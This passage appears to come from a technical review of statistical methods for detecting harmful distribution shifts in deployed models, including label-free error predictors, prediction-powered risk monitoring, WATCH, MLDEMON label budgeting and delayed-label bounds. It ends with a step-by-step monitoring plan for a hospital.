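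In the experiments, this assumption held only about half the time. The violations were small, often less than one percentage point, but someone without target labels cannot check their size. Even when the bound holds, the monitor can fail to detect harm. In the one-dimensional example, the predictor would learn to flag only inputs near the cut-off at 0.42, so it would miss every mistake above 1 if the correct label dropped back to 0 there.

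Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts in four tabular datasets. They left some groups out of f's training data and gradually brought them back. The predictors were weak, explaining 10–26% of the variation in f's errors, but the monitor still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which averages the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison is imperfect because each method is scored against the shifts it would have flagged if given the true errors.

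Natural shifts were harder to detect. Models trained on one US state's 2014 census data predicted incomes in other states and years. The flagging method detected 48% of harmful shifts, with 2% false alarms, while averaging detected 1%. These experiments used a more sensitive version of the test, which checks for a rise in mistakes that the predictor flags. This version can raise an alarm even when f's total error has not changed, if a larger share of the mistakes fall among flagged inputs.

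### Correcting predictions with a few labels

A small number of target labels can correct the predictor. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the label of every input, and buy true labels for a few of them. In each round, their estimate of f's error is

η × (apparent error on unlabelled inputs) + (true error on labelled inputs) − η × (apparent error on labelled inputs).

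"Apparent error" is f's error if the guessed labels are treated as correct, and η sets how much the estimate relies on those labels. Suppose the apparent error is 20% on 1,000 unlabelled patients and 16% on 100 labelled patients, and the true error on the labelled patients is 22%. With η = 1, the estimate is 20 + 22 − 16 = 26%.

Both groups of patients come from the same distribution, so the first and last terms cancel on average, however bad the guesses are. The false alarm guarantee therefore holds however much the second model declines, as long as true labels for a random sample arrive in every round. The label-free method of Amoukou and colleagues loses its guarantee when false flags increase.

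Bad guesses can still slow the method down. Suppose the true and apparent error rates are both 20%, each round has one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs, and η is 1. If the correlation between true and apparent mistakes is 0.8, the variance of a round's estimate falls from 0.16 to 0.075. If it is only 0.3, the variance rises to 0.235. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust η using data from earlier rounds. The bound also has to cover a wider range of possible values, so with a poor second model the method can be slower than using the labels alone.

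In one experiment, photographs gradually became noisier, with one label per round. The average error crossed the limit in round 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about round 760 and the labels-only method at about round 800, while a label-free monitor raised none. In another experiment, a small language model began to receive harder questions in round 200. The alarm came at about round 450 on average when GPT-4.1 guessed the labels and round 509 when a much smaller model did, compared with about round 530 for labels alone. The savings are modest. The settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many hospitals would find too high.

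### Ignoring shifts that weighting can correct

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses betting, but against a different hypothesis, that nothing has changed. When the label for a new input arrives, the method scores how badly f predicted it and ranks that score among the scores of earlier labelled examples. Under the hypothesis, every rank is equally likely. A gambler bets on unusual ranks, and a large gain is evidence of change.

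On its own, this would also flag harmless changes, so a second gambler watches only the inputs. When it detects a change, the method starts to apply estimated importance weights to the earlier examples, so that all ranks are again equally likely under a mild covariate shift. If the first gambler still wins, either the labels have changed or the weights are wrong, perhaps because the target has moved beyond the range of the source data. If only the first gambler wins, concept shift is the more likely explanation. The false alarm guarantee assumes that the weights are right. A corrected version of the paper adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that new data may depend on which values came before but not on their order.

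After artificial concept shifts in three tabular datasets, WATCH needed 116 to 190 labelled examples on average to raise an alarm, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needed 537 to 803. When both methods also used repeated restarts, the difference was much smaller, and on one dataset there was none. The methods also detect different changes, because WATCH can flag a change in f's mistakes that does not raise its error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas had already found that standard versions of WATCH's type of test often miss slow changes and changes present from the first day, because the shifted data soon become the baseline.

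### When to buy a label

A hospital that can label only a few patients must decide which ones and when. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDEMON*, combine regular checks with extra checks when the inputs look unusual. They assume that f's accuracy can change by at most Δ from one patient to the next. Their rule estimates accuracy from the n most recent expert labels and sets the longest permitted interval between labels at

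k_max = (ℓ − √(ln(2/ε) / 2n)) / (½nΔ),

where ε is the tolerated error of the estimate and ℓ is normally equal to ε. If labels come k patients apart, they are on average ½nk patients old, so accuracy may have drifted by ½nkΔ since then. Sampling error takes up the rest of the tolerance.

With ε = 0.1, n = 400 and Δ = 0.000001, the hospital must label at least one patient in 194. If it only needs to know whether accuracy is above a required level, ℓ can be the distance between the estimate and that level. If accuracy is 20 points above the requirement, labeling one patient in 694 is enough. The budget sets the shortest interval. Between these limits, the rule has the hospital label patients more often when the current inputs look more unusual than earlier ones.

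In the worst case, the share of patients that need labels grows as Δ/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the tolerated error takes about eight times as many labels. Ginart and colleagues prove that no rule can do substantially better. They also prove that requesting labels only when inputs look unusual can fail completely, because a concept shift may leave the inputs unchanged. On eight data streams, including emails and photographs of faces, their rule had the best trade-off between labels and accuracy in 19 of 24 comparisons. The rule assumes that experts answer instantly and correctly.

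Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, shows how unlabelled inputs can reduce the delay in detecting harm. Suppose the budget allows labels for a share b of patients while nothing has changed, and the monitoring rule may label everyone once there are signs of harm. If the rule uses only past labels, its worst-case delay includes a wait of about 1/b patients for the next label, or about 100 patients at b = 1%. A harmful change in the inputs can trigger labelling during this wait. Cao uses the inputs only to decide when to label, and only the labels can trigger an alarm.

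Cao tested this on models trained on Californian census data. When harmful shifts changed the inputs, the best of three label-only rules took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect them as the input-triggered rule. But in one test where only the labels changed, with a label budget of 0.2%, the input-triggered rule missed the change in all 500 runs. A combined rule that split the budget equally missed it in 49 of them.

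Input triggers can also lead to many label requests when the model has improved. The shifts from California to Washington, DC, and to South Dakota were of similar size, but the income model's error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. The input-triggered rule still requested more than 99% of all labels in DC. The budget limited requests only while the data were unchanged, so a hospital needs a separate limit on labels after a trigger.

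### Late labels and labels that the model has changed

Labels that arrive late measure a model's past error, which may differ from its current error. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) accounts for this by adding a drift allowance to the error bound. If labels take d months to arrive and the monitor pools W months of them, their average age is d + (W − 1)/2 months. The allowance is this age times the largest plausible monthly change in error.

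Suppose labels take three months to arrive, the hospital gets 200 a month, and the error can rise by at most half a point per month. With Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, the margin for sampling error and the allowance for rising error add up to 10.2 points for one month of labels, 6.3 for six months and 9.0 for two years. The hospital must choose the window before it sees the errors, because choosing the most favourable window afterwards would invalidate the bound.

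Labels that arrive early may also be unrepresentative. The loan data in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) include only loans whose outcome was already settled. Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers default within a year, 200 repay early and 700 are still paying. The settled loans then show a default rate of 33%, although only 10% of all borrowers have defaulted. It is safer to choose a random group at the start and wait for all of its outcomes. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) proves that an error bound can remain valid with late labels, even if earlier results determine how many labels to buy, as long as the examples within each window are chosen at random.

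The model's own decisions can distort labels too. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A hospital alert may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted illness. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would have developed sepsis and early treatment saves 10 of them, the records show only 30 correct alerts, which makes the model look less accurate than it is. A bank can get some of the missing labels by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject, if the losses are acceptable. A hospital cannot ethically withhold treatment to get labels, but clinicians who do not know the model's score can judge from the patient's record before the alert whether the patient was already becoming ill.

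### A monitoring plan

These results suggest the following order of work.

1. Before deployment, freeze f and write down exactly what counts as a correct label. Measure f's error on source data that played no part in training. Choose the tolerance by asking how large a rise would justify withdrawing or retraining the model, and choose an acceptable chance of a false alarm. If the hospital tracks several measures, such as missed cases and false alerts, it must divide that chance among them.
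2. Log every input, f's output and confidence, the version of f, the time, any action that staff took, and the date on which the label arrived. Record each patient's probability of selection for labelling as well. If the hospital labels one in ten unusual patients and one in 100 others, each label must count for 10 or 100 patients in the error estimate.
3. Test the inputs and outputs without labels, and check for missing fields and changed units. Estimates from confidence and batch tests such as Detectron or D3M can add further warnings. Use all of these to decide where to look, and set their thresholds on past source data so that the hospital can afford the checks. A daily test at the 0.5% level fires about twice a year when nothing has changed.
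4. Spend about half the label budget on a steady random sample, however normal the inputs look. Keep the other half for periods when a warning fires, with an upper limit. If many inputs fall where the source has no data, buy labels there before relying on f.
5. Feed the true labels into a confidence sequence and restart it at planned intervals. Raise the alarm when its lower bound crosses the threshold. Track an upper bound as well, because the absence of an alarm may only mean that there are too few labels. In the worked example, an observed error of 10% after a year would give an upper bound of 14.4%.
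6. After an alarm, first limit the harm, for instance by returning to the earlier procedure for high-risk decisions. Then look for data faults and changes in the definition of the label. Draw about 600 new random labels to measure the current error, because the labels that set off an alarm tend to exaggerate the rise.
7. Choose the repair according to the cause. If f still ranks patients well, a new alert threshold may be enough, as with the second version of Epic's model. If the same kinds of patients now have different correct labels, f needs retraining on new labels. Test the repaired model on labels that played no part in the repair, and start a new confidence sequence for it.
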